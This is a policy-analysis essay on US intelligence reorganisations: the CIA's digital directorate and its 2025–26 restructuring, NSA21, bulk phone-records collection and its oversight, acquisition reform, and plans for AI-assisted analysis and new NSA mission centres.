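The best public evidence about the new directorate comes from a security failure at its Center for Cyber Intelligence. In the spring of 2016 Joshua Schulte, a CIA programmer, stole a large collection of the centre's hacking tools. The CIA did not learn of the theft until WikiLeaks began publishing the material in March 2017. A CIA task force concluded that the centre had put building cyber weapons ahead of securing its own systems. It called the centre's everyday security "woefully lax" and found, for instance,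 that staff had shared administrators' passwords.

The theft happened about six months after the directorate opened, so the bad habits were probably older. Still, one official was now responsible for both the hackers and the computer staff, which should have made weaknesses between the two easier to spot. Outsiders learned of the task force's findings in 2020, when Senator Ron Wyden released part of its report.

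Brennan needed no new law for any of this, so the separation of powers did not hinder him. The directorate opened seven months after he announced it. Zegart had warned at the Wilson Center that structural reform would not be enough, and a new directorate was the kind of change a director could make most easily. The directorate lasted about ten years, until the CIA's latest reorganisation.

### The NSA merges attack and defence

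In February 2016, Admiral Michael Rogers, the second NSA director after Hayden, announced a plan called NSA21. For decades, one NSA directorate had intercepted foreign communications and another had protected American government systems. When either found a flaw in widely used software, the interceptors would want to keep it secret and use it against foreign targets, while the defenders would want the manufacturer to fix it.

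Rogers argued that both jobs needed the same technical knowledge, and he combined them in a single Directorate of Operations. In December 2013, a review group appointed by President Obama had instead recommended moving the defensive directorate out of the NSA, partly so that companies would find it easier to trust. The NSA gave itself about two years to complete the merger and did not publish the cost.

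In October 2019 Rogers's successor, Paul Nakasone, opened a separate Cybersecurity Directorate under Anne Neuberger, which gave defence its own leader again and a public face. In January 2020 the NSA announced that it had told Microsoft about a serious flaw in Windows instead of keeping it for its own use. The new directorate only partly reversed the merger, because it still drew on foreign intelligence about hackers and the NSA's own hacking stayed in Operations.

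Current and former officials told Matishak in 2026 that NSA21 had failed and had created more bureaucratic confusion. They spoke anonymously, while the NSA was preparing to replace its directorates entirely and criticism of the old structure was convenient. Nakasone's decision to restore a separate home for cyber defence, less than four years after Rogers had abolished it, is stronger evidence.

NSA21 also shows a weakness in Zegart's method. She counts the reforms that agencies failed to adopt, which assumes that the reforms were good ideas. Here the review group wanted to separate attack and defence and the NSA's director wanted to merge them, so they could not both have been right. Zegart's account of the 1990s can also be challenged, because the CIA had opened a counterterrorism centre in 1986 and a unit on Osama bin Laden in 1996. By her test these changes could still be too small or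 too slow. But a theory that flexible can explain almost any result, since a success such as In-Q-Tel can be attributed to avoiding the obstacles to reform and a failure to the strength of those obstacles.

In *Erik Dahl reviews Amy Zegart, Spying Blind*, Dahl still considered the book the most comprehensive academic study of the failures before the September 11 attacks. Zegart's argument is most convincing about reforms that need several institutions to agree, such as the 2004 law. It is less useful for Trailblazer and NSA21, which a director could order without a new law and which turned out badly.

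### Americans' phone records

The NSA could change quickly when the president secretly ordered it to. In October 2001 Bush authorised a set of surveillance programmes without asking Congress or the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. Telephone companies began giving the NSA bulk records showing who had called whom, when and for how long, but not what they had said. The Intercept reported that the wider effort, known as Stellar Wind, used some of ThinThread's analytical software without its privacy protections.

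In May 2006 the government moved the phone records programme under the surveillance court. It relied on Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which allowed the FBI to obtain business records relevant to a terrorism investigation. The government argued that every American's records were relevant because the calls of unknown terrorists might be among them, and a judge accepted this argument in secret. The court then renewed the order about every ninety days, according to the privacy board's overview of its report, reproduced in *PCLOB on NSA metadata collection* (2014).

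The NSA kept the records for five years. Under the court's rules, an analyst could begin a search only from a number reasonably suspected of being linked to terrorism. The analyst could then look at that number's contacts, their contacts and, in a third step, the contacts of those. If each number had 75 new contacts, the third step alone would reach 75 × 75 × 75, or about 422,000 numbers. In 2012 the NSA used around 300 starting numbers.

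The court depended on the NSA to report its own mistakes. In January 2009 the Justice Department told the judges that the NSA had been comparing each day's new records with a list of 17,835 numbers, only 1,935 of which met the required standard. This had gone on since the court's first order, nearly three years earlier. The judges tightened the rules for several months but let the collection continue.

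Congress's intelligence committees, which had not existed for most of SHAMROCK's history, also knew about the programme. Congress renewed Section 215 in 2010 and 2011, though many members voted without reading the classified explanation. At a public hearing in March 2013, Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered, "No, sir." Wyden knew this was false but could not say so because the programme was classified.

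Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave the court's order to journalists, who published it in June 2013. Officials at first defended the programme by saying that it and Section 702, which covers foreigners' communications, had together helped to disrupt 54 terrorist plots. In October the NSA's director, Keith Alexander, conceded that the phone records had mattered in only one or two cases.

The review group that wanted to split the NSA concluded that the phone records had not been essential to preventing attacks. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which had access to classified documents, reported in January 2014 that it had "not identified a single instance" in which the programme made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States. It found one case in seven years in which the records had arguably helped identify an unknown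 suspect, a man who had sent money to a Somali militant group and was not planning an attack.

ABA Journal's *NSA phone records collection program is illegal and ineffective* reported that three of the board's five members supported its conclusions and two disagreed. The dissenters thought that counting foiled plots was too narrow a test, because the records could also show quickly that a foreign plot had no American connection. But investigators could have got much of that benefit by requesting the records of particular suspects.

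The majority also found no valid legal basis for the programme, according to the law firm Hunton. A federal appeals court reached a similar conclusion about Section 215 in May 2015. The section was due to expire on 1 June, so members of Congress who wanted to keep any of its powers had to vote on a replacement.

Obama signed the USA FREEDOM Act on 2 June. The law banned bulk collection under Section 215 and left the records with the telephone companies. The NSA now needed a court order for records connected to a specific person, account or device, and could follow the contacts for two steps instead of three. The law also gave the surveillance court a panel of outside lawyers who could argue against the government in important cases. The NSA stopped using this narrower system in 2019, after phone companies had sent it records it had no right to receive.

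| | SHAMROCK | Phone records |
|---|---|---|
| Collection began | August 1945 | October 2001 |
| Public exposure | November 1975 | June 2013 |
| New law | October 1978 | June 2015 |
| Delay before exposure | 30 years 3 months | 11 years 8 months |
| Delay after exposure | 2 years 11 months | 2 years |
| Total delay | 33 years 2 months | 13 years 8 months |

About 85% of the delay over the phone records came before Snowden's disclosure, compared with about 90% for SHAMROCK. *USA Today* had described the collection in May 2006, but the government did not confirm it, and people who tried to challenge it in court could not prove that the NSA had their records. The judges who approved the programme and the committee members who oversaw it had known about it for seven years before the public did, counting from the court's first order.

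## The CIA's reorganisation, 2025–2026

At his confirmation hearing in January 2025, John Ratcliffe promised to make the CIA less averse to risk. Over the next year and a half he gave the agency's hackers a higher rank, replaced its process for buying technology and broke up the Directorate of Digital Innovation, which John Brennan had opened in 2015. He presented all three changes in a speech on 30 June 2026 at an Amazon cloud-computing event in Washington.

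### Taking the digital directorate apart

According to the CIA's *Intelligence in a Digital World* (2024), by 2024 the digital directorate handled AI and acquisitions as well as computer systems, hacking and open-source intelligence (intelligence from public material). Ratcliffe turned the directorate into the Directorate of Mission Systems, which concentrates on cybersecurity, data and infrastructure.

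The CIA's hacking unit, the Center for Cyber Intelligence, became a mission centre in October 2025. The CIA told Congress but made no public announcement, possibly because of that autumn's government shutdown, according to The Record. CIA director John Ratcliffe also dissolved the Transnational and Technology Mission Center, which the Biden administration had created partly to find new technologies for gathering intelligence. Other offices doing similar work took over its functions.

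It is less clear where the open-source work went. Ratcliffe said only that Mission Systems does not do it, and the CIA's public list of the new organisations he has created does not mention it. Its location matters to other agencies too, because in 2024 the CIA's Open Source Enterprise set the standards for open-source work across the intelligence community. *Open Source at a Critical Point in History*, a commentary in the CIA's own journal, suggested that analysts could use public information, for example, to spot possible Chinese preparations for war.

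| Work | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Networks, data and cyber defence | Directorate of Digital Innovation | Directorate of Mission Systems |
| Hacking foreign networks | Center for Cyber Intelligence, inside the digital directorate | Center for Cyber Intelligence, a mission centre under the director |
| Open-source intelligence | Open Source Enterprise, inside the digital directorate | Outside Mission Systems; Ratcliffe named no new home |
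| Finding new technologies for intelligence work | Transnational and Technology Mission Center, among others | Other offices; the centre no longer exists |
| Purchasing | Office of Acquisition Management | Office of the Procurement Executive |
| Dealing with technology companies | Several offices | Office of Corporate Partnerships, alongside several others |

Ratcliffe did not say which unit is now responsible for AI, though he named it as a field in which the CIA must excel.

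He called the cyber centre a sword and Mission Systems a shield. Less than two years earlier, the CIA had argued for keeping attack and defence together to improve coordination. There are reasons to separate them, since the head of a directorate that keeps thousands of computers running has little time for espionage, and hackers who report to the director can ask for money themselves. But the centre had been neglecting its own security when Joshua Schulte stole its hacking tools in 2016. The people best able to correct that now work in a different division, and a dispute between the two would probably have to go to the director's office.

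Deputy director Michael Ellis has offered the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026 as evidence that the change worked. Otto (2026), in *CIA’s Michael Ellis says cyber intelligence is changing how the agency operates*, reported his claim that the centre's hacking produced the intelligence that let American forces seize Maduro within four minutes of landing. Ellis did not explain how hacking established where Maduro was. The raid came only about three months after the centre's promotion, so its staff had probably gained much of their access to Venezuelan networks under the old structure. Even if Ellis is right about the hacking, the raid is weak evidence that the reorganisation worked.

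A former CIA official raised a different problem, telling The Record that a more aggressive CIA centre could end up competing with the military for the same targets. If the administration wants to deter foreign hackers by retaliating, the official expected the Pentagon to do it through Cyber Command.

### Buying technology in six months

On 9 February 2026 the CIA announced a new acquisition framework. It is run by the chief procurement officer, Efstathia Fragogiannis, who joined the CIA from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in November 2025. An unnamed CIA official told the news outlet Nextgov/FCW that slow purchasing had created obstacles for innovative new companies and that competition with China made reform more urgent, according to Washington Technology's *CIA announces new acquisition framework to speed tech adoption* (2026).

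The CIA has published only an outline of the process. A company registers on an unclassified website that lists opportunities, or sends in a description of its product. The CIA promises to reply within 45 days if it is interested. A central office then vets the supplier, which should spare different parts of the agency from checking the same company separately. Officials close to the need decide whether to buy, because Ratcliffe has pushed authority down to the lowest level he can. Before officers can use the product, the CIA must also grant it operating authority, which is permission to run on the agency's systems. The framework is supposed to shorten the time from defining a need to granting that permission.

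The framework has separate routes for essential tools, prototypes and the modernisation of core systems. The CIA says these routes draw on its "unique authorities", its special legal powers for spending money. Such powers let Richard Bissell pay for the U-2 without vouchers. MeriTalk noted that the agency did not specify which of these powers it would use.

Fragogiannis has been more open about the change in attitude. At an intelligence conference, she described cutting the number of reviews, moving away from procedures that add unnecessary compliance work, and getting staff "more comfortable operating in the gray", according to GovCIO Media's *IC Agencies ‘Operate in the Gray’ to Accelerate Acquisition*. Some of those reviews may have been pointless, but outsiders can't tell which without a list of the ones she removed.

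Under the old process a slow purchase took 33 months or longer, counting the security assessment. Ratcliffe set a goal of six months for most acquisitions and announced nearly 400 purchases in half a year. These figures are harder to compare than they look:

- Fragogiannis said the average was already six months, while Ratcliffe described six months as a goal for most purchases. A few very slow ones could raise the average well above six months even if he met his goal.
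- The old figure covered technology for the entire agency. Ratcliffe did not say how many of the 400 purchases were that large, and a software licence for one office should always have been quicker.
- Less than five months passed between the framework's announcement and the speech. If he counted a full six months of purchases, some of them came before the announcement.
- In September, ten weeks later, Ellis gave the total as more than 400. He was probably repeating the same count.

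Early results also make any new process look faster than it is, because the slow purchases haven't finished yet. Suppose the CIA starts 500 purchases in February, 300 that take four months and 200 that take eighteen. By August it has completed 300, at an average of four months. The average for all 500 will be 9.6 months, but nobody can calculate it until the following year.

Even an accurate average would not show whether anyone used the products, which is how the CIA judged success in its early account of In-Q-Tel. Ratcliffe did not say how many of the 400 purchases were in use, had passed a security assessment or had since been abandoned. *The Intelligence Community's Acquisition Revolution*, a Cipher Brief opinion piece broadly in favour of the reform, argued that agencies need to "buy smarter" as well as faster, by choosing products that work securely with their existing systems.

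The new Office of Corporate Partnerships is supposed to give companies a single point of access. Ratcliffe admitted that the CIA had not always coordinated its approaches to companies well. But the CIA's web page for prospective partners, *Technology Collaboration*, still directs them to three internal offices and three outside organisations, but not to the new office. The page may be out of date.

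At the same event, Amazon offered the intelligence agencies up to $1 billion in credits, through October 2030, for moving their work onto its cloud. FedScoop reported in *CIA restructures tech, acquisition offices for the age of AI* that Amazon expects the CIA to use the offer. Ellis had said in April that the CIA wanted several AI vendors so that no single company could constrain it, and NSPM-11 now orders agencies to guard against such constraints in their contracts. The credits would reduce the cost of moving, but an agency may find it expensive to leave one company's cloud once its data is there.

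### Analysts and their AI coworkers

Ellis expects AI "coworkers" in all of the CIA's analytic software within two years, Semafor reported, and within a decade he wants officers to manage teams of AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. At first, the coworkers would sort incoming material and point out trends for analysts to review. In September, Ellis said that AI could reduce some tasks from hundreds of hours to a few, but he did not give an error rate.

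The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which serves the military, has taken a different approach to open-source work by merging its open-source staff with the National Media Exploitation Center, which had coordinated several agencies' analysis of documents and other media since 2001. In Federal News Network's *DIA consolidates open source, media exploitation organizations* (2026), a DIA official, Kirkpatrick, said the merger had already brought "great dividends" through deeper analysis. The article also reported that the DIA made the change while it was losing staff and after a review had found duplicated technical support, so the merger was probably meant partly to save money. *DIA Expands AI, OSINT Efforts for Cyber Intelligence Missions* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the DIA has since expanded its use of AI and open-source material to support cyber intelligence and help analysts with growing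 volumes of data.

GovCIO Media noted that leaders of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite images and maps, have also described using AI to speed up their work. Some AI mistakes are easier to catch at the NGA than at the CIA. An NGA analyst can check a model's count of aircraft against the photograph, but a CIA analyst may have to wait months to find out whether a model was right about a foreign leader's intentions.

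The CIA may also have less attention to spare for such checks. Intelligence Online's *À Langley, John Ratcliffe muscle les opérations au détriment de l'analyse* (2026) reported in November that Ratcliffe was strengthening operations to the detriment of analysis, and that analysts had noticed.

### Testing a machine's draft

Every finished report, whether a person or AI drafts it, has to meet the common standards in Intelligence Community Directive 203. Congress required such standards in the 2004 intelligence reform law, partly because of the mistaken judgment that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. ODNI first issued them in 2007 and last approved a revision in June 2023, according to its *IC Analytic Standards*.

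The directive sets five analytic standards, as McMahon (2024) explained in a report for Harvard's Belfer Center. Analysis must be objective, timely, free of political influence, based on all available sources and consistent with nine tradecraft standards. These require analysts to describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty, separate information from assumptions and judgments, and consider alternatives. Analysts must also make the report relevant to its reader, argue logically, explain any change from earlier judgments, be accurate and use visual material where it helps. A companion directive, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, governs how they cite sources.

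ODNI's *Analytic Standards* gives analysts a scale of seven expressions for probability. "Likely", for example, means 55 to 80 percent, and "roughly even chance" means 45 to 55 percent. Confidence is separate and concerns the quality of the evidence and reasoning, so a person can have high confidence that a fair coin has an even chance of landing heads.

Take the earlier question of whether a hostile state is about to move bombers towards its border. Suppose a model has read the satellite report, the translated radio messages and the newspapers, and produces this draft:

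> The country is likely to move bombers to its border this week. Satellite imagery, intercepted messages and press reports confirm that fourteen aircraft are preparing to leave the base. We have high confidence in this judgment.

The draft reads well and uses an approved expression of probability. A reviewer who checks its citations finds that the press reports describe a commercial photograph of the same parked aircraft, so they add nothing about where the aircraft will go. The intercept contains the phrase "ready by Friday", but the model left out the linguist's note that the speaker might have meant fuel trucks. The draft therefore fails on sourcing. It also presents the judgment that the aircraft are preparing to leave as if it were a fact shown in the satellite imagery.

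It fails on alternatives as well. Older reports show that bombers gathered at the base before exercises in each of the past two years, and last week's report judged another exercise more likely than a deployment. The draft reverses that judgment without mentioning it. The reviewer might rewrite it like this:

> The bombers are likely gathering for an exercise, as they did in the past two years. Fourteen were at the base on Tuesday, up from six a week earlier. We have low confidence in this judgment because it depends on one photograph and an ambiguous message. Fuel convoys near the border would make a deployment more likely.

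Ellis wants software to compare drafts with the tradecraft standards. It could easily spot a missing alternative or an unexplained level of confidence, but it would have to go back to the original translation to find the linguist's lost caveat. A model that misread the translation while drafting might misread it again while checking.

An overseer could check a model's probabilities against outcomes across many reports. If the model called 200 events "likely" and 90 of them happened, the rate was 45 percent, well below the 55 to 80 percent that "likely" is supposed to mean. For this check, the CIA would have to record which judgments a machine had drafted and what happened afterwards. Keeping these records would take little effort if the CIA started before it introduced the AI coworkers, but they would be hard to reconstruct later.

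Some practitioners already find the standards awkward. One contributor to The Cipher Brief called the probability scale restrictive and said that the best analysis often reaches a policymaker by email or phone. Another complained that usefulness to the reader comes only fifth among the nine tradecraft standards. A model makes the scale less of a burden because it can insert an approved expression every time, but it can also let analysts skip the thinking about evidence that choosing between "likely" and "very likely" requires.

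In *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, published in the CIA's journal, Pfaff (2026) argued that fluent, confident text makes it harder for readers to judge whether its writer understands the subject. Pfaff also warned that AI could reduce the exchanges with mentors through which junior analysts learn judgment, and could push reports towards mainstream interpretations even though the standards value dissent. Any harm to junior analysts may take longest to appear, because the people now checking AI drafts learned by writing their own.

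The executive branch mostly enforces the standards itself. Agencies evaluate their own reports and train their analysts each year, and ODNI has an ombuds for concerns about analysis. The head of an agency can also intervene. In February 2026 the CIA announced in its *News and Stories* that Ratcliffe had retracted intelligence products as biased. A director who finds bias should correct it, but Ratcliffe is a political appointee, and the standards also forbid political influence. Someone independent would need to compare the retracted reports with their sources to determine whether he had applied the standards fairly.

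### The argument over "smart risks"

Ratcliffe told his audience in June that the CIA would take "smart risks", experiment and correct its course, because no approach to new technology is free of risk. He is right that delay is also risky, since foreign services may adopt a better tool while the CIA is still assessing an older one. A cautious official who blocks a bad product can point to the harm avoided, but nobody records the intelligence lost because a good product came late. Bureaucracies therefore tend to move too slowly, and a director may have to push hard to get them to a sensible speed.

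But the CIA can only correct mistakes it notices. Customers report a faulty app within hours, but if a model mistranslates an intercept, the analyst may never find out, because the people whose messages are intercepted don't report errors. This secrecy makes it hard for the CIA to learn by trial and error unless it deliberately looks for mistakes, for instance by having linguists retranslate a random sample of messages every week.

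Some mistakes, such as revealing an agent's name to a foreign service, also can't be undone by withdrawing the tool that caused them. This is a particular concern with the "data sprint" that Ratcliffe announced to standardise the agency's data and make it easier to find and combine. AI tools need data in that form, but it is also more useful to a thief. Schulte was an insider with access to one centre's tools, and an intruder in a better connected system might reach much more.

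In November the CIA and ODNI discovered a breach of an unclassified system for analysing open-source intelligence. A source told Starks (2026, *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI*) that the breach exposed no classified information and put no other system at risk. Ben Bernstein of the security firm Huntress said an adversary could still learn what analysts were searching for, and so what the United States did and did not know. No public evidence connects the breach with the new acquisition process, but it weakens the idea that unclassified work is a safe place for experiments. It also affected open-source intelligence at a time when Ratcliffe had not publicly said where that work would move.

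The case for speed is therefore strongest where officers can check the results and undo any damage, as with a translation tool that runs on a separate system with a small set of messages. It is weakest for tools that connect many sources of secret data or draft judgments that nobody will test for months. Ratcliffe's six-month goal applies to most acquisitions, but he did not say which should take longer.

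## The NSA's reorganisation, 2026

The NSA has disclosed very little about its reorganisation, whereas the CIA explained its own in speeches and press releases. In early September 2026 General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the NSA and US Cyber Command, told NSA staff that the agency would form five mission centres. Most of what outsiders know about the plan comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously.

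### The five centres

Each of the five centres (China, cybersecurity, AI, combat support and global intelligence) will have its own chief. Matishak reported that Rudd gave the agency 30 days to make the changes and that a former official expected every centre to be able to carry out its missions by January 2027. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA plans major reorganization with new AI, China and cyber centers*, reported that the work would begin in October. Rudd's 30 days ended at about that time, so they were probably a deadline for starting the new structure rather than finishing it.

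Hardly any of this is official, and the NSA did not answer Matishak's request for comment. The list of five subjects is fairly reliable because several outlets reported it, but the January date comes from one former official. The agency has confirmed some related changes. In January the NSA (2026) announced that Tim Kosiba would be its deputy director and senior civilian leader, and in July a spokesperson discussed the new name of its hacking unit.

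Reports differ on what happens to the old directorates. Matishak's sources said that the centres would replace them. Otto, summarising a Washington Post report, wrote only that the NSA was creating five new organisations, each under a "newly elevated" mission director, which could mean adding them to the existing structure.

The old structure makes a complete replacement hard to picture. NSA's *The New Design*, a chart from the NSA21 reorganisation of 2016, shows six directorates, and the agency added a cybersecurity directorate in 2019. The matches below are guesses based on the names.

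| Directorate | Closest new centre |
|---|---|
| Operations | China, combat support and global intelligence |
| Cybersecurity | Cybersecurity |
| Research | Possibly AI |
| Capabilities | Possibly AI |
| Business Management and Acquisition | None |
| Workforce Support Activities | None |
| Engagement and Policy | None |

The NSA will still have to sign contracts, pay staff and keep its computers running. Either some of the directorates will survive, perhaps under other names, or each centre will do part of this work. Rudd had also left smaller questions open in September, including the future of the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, through which the NSA works with private companies.

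Little more has come out since October. Matishak's sources said that the NSA had already selected some of the chiefs, including the head of AI, and might name them internally on 14 September. Neither their names nor a description of the AI centre's duties appears to have become public. Rudd doesn't seem to have discussed the plan at an open hearing of Congress, though the intelligence committees may have heard more in private. The main news has been a November report by Intelligence Online, *En parallèle de sa réorganisation, la NSA relance ses embauches* (2026), that the NSA had started hiring again.

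### Faster intelligence for the military

At his confirmation hearing in January, Rudd, who served for decades in Special Forces, told the Senate Intelligence Committee that his "first priority is speed", followed by scale, innovation and integration. He was speaking eight months before he presented the plan, so his testimony is good evidence of his thinking but doesn't show why he chose these five centres. Matishak's sources said, more specifically, that Rudd, Kosiba and the NSA's executive director, Darren Turner, all want the agency's intelligence to reach military customers sooner.

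Speed matters more to some of the NSA's customers than to others. If an intercepted radio message gives away the position of a mobile missile launcher, a commander may have an hour to act before the launcher moves. A diplomat preparing for talks next month can easily wait an extra day for a translated message, and benefits if a second linguist has checked it.

AI and a new structure can both save time, but at different steps. *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the NSA's cybersecurity chief expects AI to make tasks that now take days or weeks "much faster". Suppose a report takes ten hours to reach a commander: six for sorting and translation, three waiting for other offices to approve it, and one for delivery. If AI cut sorting and translation to one hour, the total would fall to five hours. If the reorganisation instead cut the wait to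 one hour, the total would fall to eight. Both changes together would reduce it to three, and Rudd could credit the new centres with the whole improvement, although AI had saved five of the seven hours. To separate the two effects, an overseer would need to know how long each step took before and after the changes.

Some of the delay before the NSA shares an intercept also serves a purpose. Staff must first apply the rules that protect information about Americans, and a reviewer may catch a mistranslation. A director who wants faster delivery should be able to say which approvals he removed and what problems they prevented.

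### One leader for the NSA and Cyber Command

Cyber Command and the NSA share resources and a campus at Fort Meade, Maryland. Since the military established the command in 2010, its commander has also led the NSA, an arrangement officials call the "dual hat".

The NSA and Cyber Command can have conflicting aims for the same foreign network. For example, NSA hackers might have been secretly reading a hostile navy's email for two years when Cyber Command asks to shut down the server in a crisis. Shutting it down would end the NSA's access and might reveal how it got in. Under the dual hat, Rudd leads both organisations and can decide himself. Two separate leaders would have to agree or take the dispute to the secretary of defense.

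Late in his first term, Trump tried to end the shared leadership of the NSA and Cyber Command, and his advisers considered trying again before his second. According to The Record's *Cyber Command, NSA to remain under single leader*, senior officials dropped the idea in 2025 because they believed separating the organisations would take up to three years and fully reassembling them another three. They apparently did so without a written White House decision. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that the administration reserved the right to review the matter.

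Some intelligence officials would still welcome separate leaders for the NSA and Cyber Command. They believe that Cyber Command hoards the NSA's resources, that the two jobs are too big for one person, or that a uniformed officer should not run the world's largest spy agency. Senior members of Congress from both parties have defended the dual hat, under which one officer leads both. Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, warned that ending it too early could make both organisations slower and less effective. Some of the strongest praise has come from officers who held both jobs. Lieutenant General William Hartman, while acting head of both, credited the arrangement with increasingly precise operations, and Paul Nakasone said a Biden-era review had found substantial benefits. Both men know the work well, but neither has run the NSA without also leading Cyber Command.

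The dual hat makes Rudd's plan easier to carry out, because he doesn't have to negotiate the new combat support centre with the head of Cyber Command. It also removes someone who might have objected, since an NSA director without a military command would have more reason to resist if combat support took translators away from work on subjects such as Russian diplomacy. But the agency answers to both ODNI and the Defense Department (Nextgov/FCW, *NSA has met 2,000-person workforce reduction goal, people familiar say*, 2025), so Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, could speak for the civilian customers. Matishak's sources couldn't tell him how the reorganisation would change the NSA's relationship with Cyber Command.

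### The return of Tailored Access Operations

Rudd's team had begun to undo NSA21 before presenting the five centres. Around the start of July, the NSA restored the name Tailored Access Operations (TAO) to its main hacking unit, which builds custom software for breaking into foreign networks. TAO dates from the early 1990s and helped create Stuxnet, the software that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme. It grew from several hundred people to more than 2,000 before NSA21 merged it into a broader structure.

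As well as restoring the name, the change reunites the developers who write the agency's tools with the operators who use them. A former employee quoted in Matishak (2026), *NSA revives 'Tailored Access Operations' name for elite hacking unit*, said that the agency had been moving the two groups closer together, but that NSA21 "split them apart instead". When a target installs a new firewall and a tool stops working, an operator needs a developer's help quickly. Other former staff expected that putting both groups in a new building would speed up operations. The former employee also saw some nostalgia in the decision, and the NSA's statement was mostly about the "powerful identity" that the name restores. Kosiba, who led the change, is a former technical director of TAO.

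TAO is expected to become part of the global intelligence centre. The China and combat support centres will also need its access to foreign networks, and their chiefs would have to request it from the global intelligence centre's chief, who is their equal in rank. The chief of any centre that housed TAO might be tempted to put that centre's requests first.

The old TAO was so separate that people called it an "NSA inside the NSA". Colleagues often didn't know where on the campus its members worked. About a decade ago a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers offered TAO's stolen hacking techniques for sale. In 2017 the WannaCry attack used one of the NSA's tools to infect 200,000 organisations in 150 countries. A closed unit may work faster, but fewer outsiders can notice when its security is poor.

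### An abandoned plan and a smaller workforce

The five centres are the NSA's second reorganisation plan in two years. The first, EVO25, began around the start of Trump's second term in January 2025 and would have consolidated the agency's offices. Matishak reported that many people saw it as a way to stop the US DOGE Service, the administration's cost-cutting body, from imposing its own plan. The NSA later abandoned EVO25 and has not explained why, but the plan may have lost support once the threat from DOGE had passed.

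The agency's leadership was also unstable. Trump fired its director, General Timothy Haugh, in April 2025, and the NSA lost its deputy director and its top lawyer. Hartman ran the agency as acting director until the Senate confirmed Rudd in March 2026. In that time the administration named two deputy directors, first Joseph Francescon and then Kosiba.

Meanwhile the NSA was losing staff. The Record's *NSA to cut up to 2,000 civilian roles* reported an order to cut 8% of civilian staff, or 1,500 to 2,000 posts. By December about 2,000 people had left, according to Nextgov/FCW's sources. Some accepted deferred resignation, which paid them for a period after they stopped working, and the agency dismissed others. A later estimate put the loss at about 2,100 people, or 8% of the workforce. But a document on a State of Maryland website gives the NSA about 39,000 civilian and military employees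 in 2024, and 2,100 is only 5.4% of that. The 8% probably refers to civilians alone, which would put their number at about 26,000.

Matishak (2026), in *NSA to host a hacker reunion in bid to rebuild secretive unit*, cited a former official who put TAO's losses in the "low dozens". That is a small share of a unit that once had 2,000 people, but replacements take a long time to train. Current and former hackers say an operator can need more than a year to gain the certificate required to work alone, after security checks stricter than the NSA's usual ones. Someone who joined when hiring resumed this autumn would not be ready until late 2027, so the centres will have to meet their January target mostly with people the NSA already has.

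Former employees could return sooner, and the agency has been trying to recruit them. It planned a reunion of TAO veterans for 28 August, with a tour of the new building and a pitch from Kosiba. Many of them still have security clearances because they work for contractors, some at Fort Meade. Rehiring a contractor may not add a person to the work, but it would let that person do tasks reserved for government employees. The organisers gathered more than 250 people in a group on the messaging app Signal, which worried some of them. One member, who doesn't plan to go back, thought the agency was recruiting because "the NSA is hurting". Pay may be another obstacle, as Otto cited a report that federal cybersecurity employees could face significant cuts.

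### One AI centre or AI staff in every mission

The AI centre could serve the whole agency, or the NSA could place most of its AI specialists inside the other four centres. A central team can test a model once for everybody, negotiate one contract with its supplier and move scarce experts to the most urgent problem. The AI centre might take on the model testing that the June executive order gave to the NSA's director, or absorb the existing AI Security Center.

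But a central team is further from the work. If its translation tool misread shipyard slang, the China centre's analysts would have to send in a request, which would join a queue with requests from three other centres. An engineer sitting beside the analysts could fix the problem that afternoon. The combat support centre might have the same trouble with army slang, though, and its own engineer would start from nothing because nobody had passed on the solution.

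Cyber Command already has AI staff. By September, Ronzelle Green, formerly head of research at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, had become its chief AI officer (Matishak, 2026, *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role*). The command's budget request for "AI for Cyber Operations" rose from $5 million in the 2026 financial year to $138 million in 2027. In its budget documents, the command calls for AI that can process large volumes of data and identify malicious activity, which the NSA also needs. Rudd will therefore oversee at least two groups of AI specialists with overlapping work, and only he can make them share it.

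TAO's experience under NSA21 supports keeping the people who adapt a tool close to the people who use it. It doesn't count against a central team for testing and contracts. Distance from users is less of a problem for that work and may even help, since engineers are poor judges of faults in tools they built for close colleagues. The AI centre could hire and train specialists and lend them to the other centres for a year or two, much as the CIA's directorates supply its mission centres. It would then function as a directorate, even without the title.

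The choice also affects outside oversight of the NSA. An inspector general could ask a central team for every model's test results, but if each mission ran its own tools, the inspector would first have to find out which tools existed.

### How fast to change

Nakasone, who sits on OpenAI's board, called the reorganisation "probably necessary" in October, but thought its success would depend on execution. One of his reasons was the speed of cyberattacks. When he took over in 2018, intruders needed hours to spread from the first computer they entered to the rest of a network. By 2025 the average was 29 minutes. Defenders used to allow one minute to notice an intrusion, ten to decide what to do and sixty to act, so today's average intruder would spread before they finished. Nakasone also thinks defenders have a temporary "defender's window" in which they can use AI better than their adversaries.

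He makes a strong case for faster tools and decisions, but it applies mainly to cybersecurity, and the NSA could buy better tools without abolishing a directorate.

A current and a former official told Matishak that Rudd and Kosiba know the pace will "break things" and that they will have to adjust as they go. Some of the damage would be minor, such as an analyst losing access to a database for a day after moving to a new centre. It would be more serious if two centres each assumed the other was watching a particular Chinese missile unit.

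The NSA moved slowly on NSA21, a two-year plan it prepared with staff surveys, focus groups and hundreds of interviews. The plan still separated TAO's developers from its operators, and the agency took ten years to reunite them. Rudd's approach could turn out better if he looks for his mistakes and reverses them within months. He could compare how long reports took to reach customers, and how often they contained errors or exposed Americans' names, before and after October. The NSA's inspector general and the intelligence committees have the authority to ask for those figures now, while the people who worked under the old structure can still explain them.

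## Suppliers that limit government use: Anthropic and Microsoft

The NSA's planned AI centre and the CIA's AI coworkers need frontier models, which private companies build and can sell with conditions. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its model Claude for two purposes, and the Pentagon declared the company a risk to national security. In September 2025 Microsoft shut off services to part of Israel's defence ministry because of how an intelligence unit was using them.

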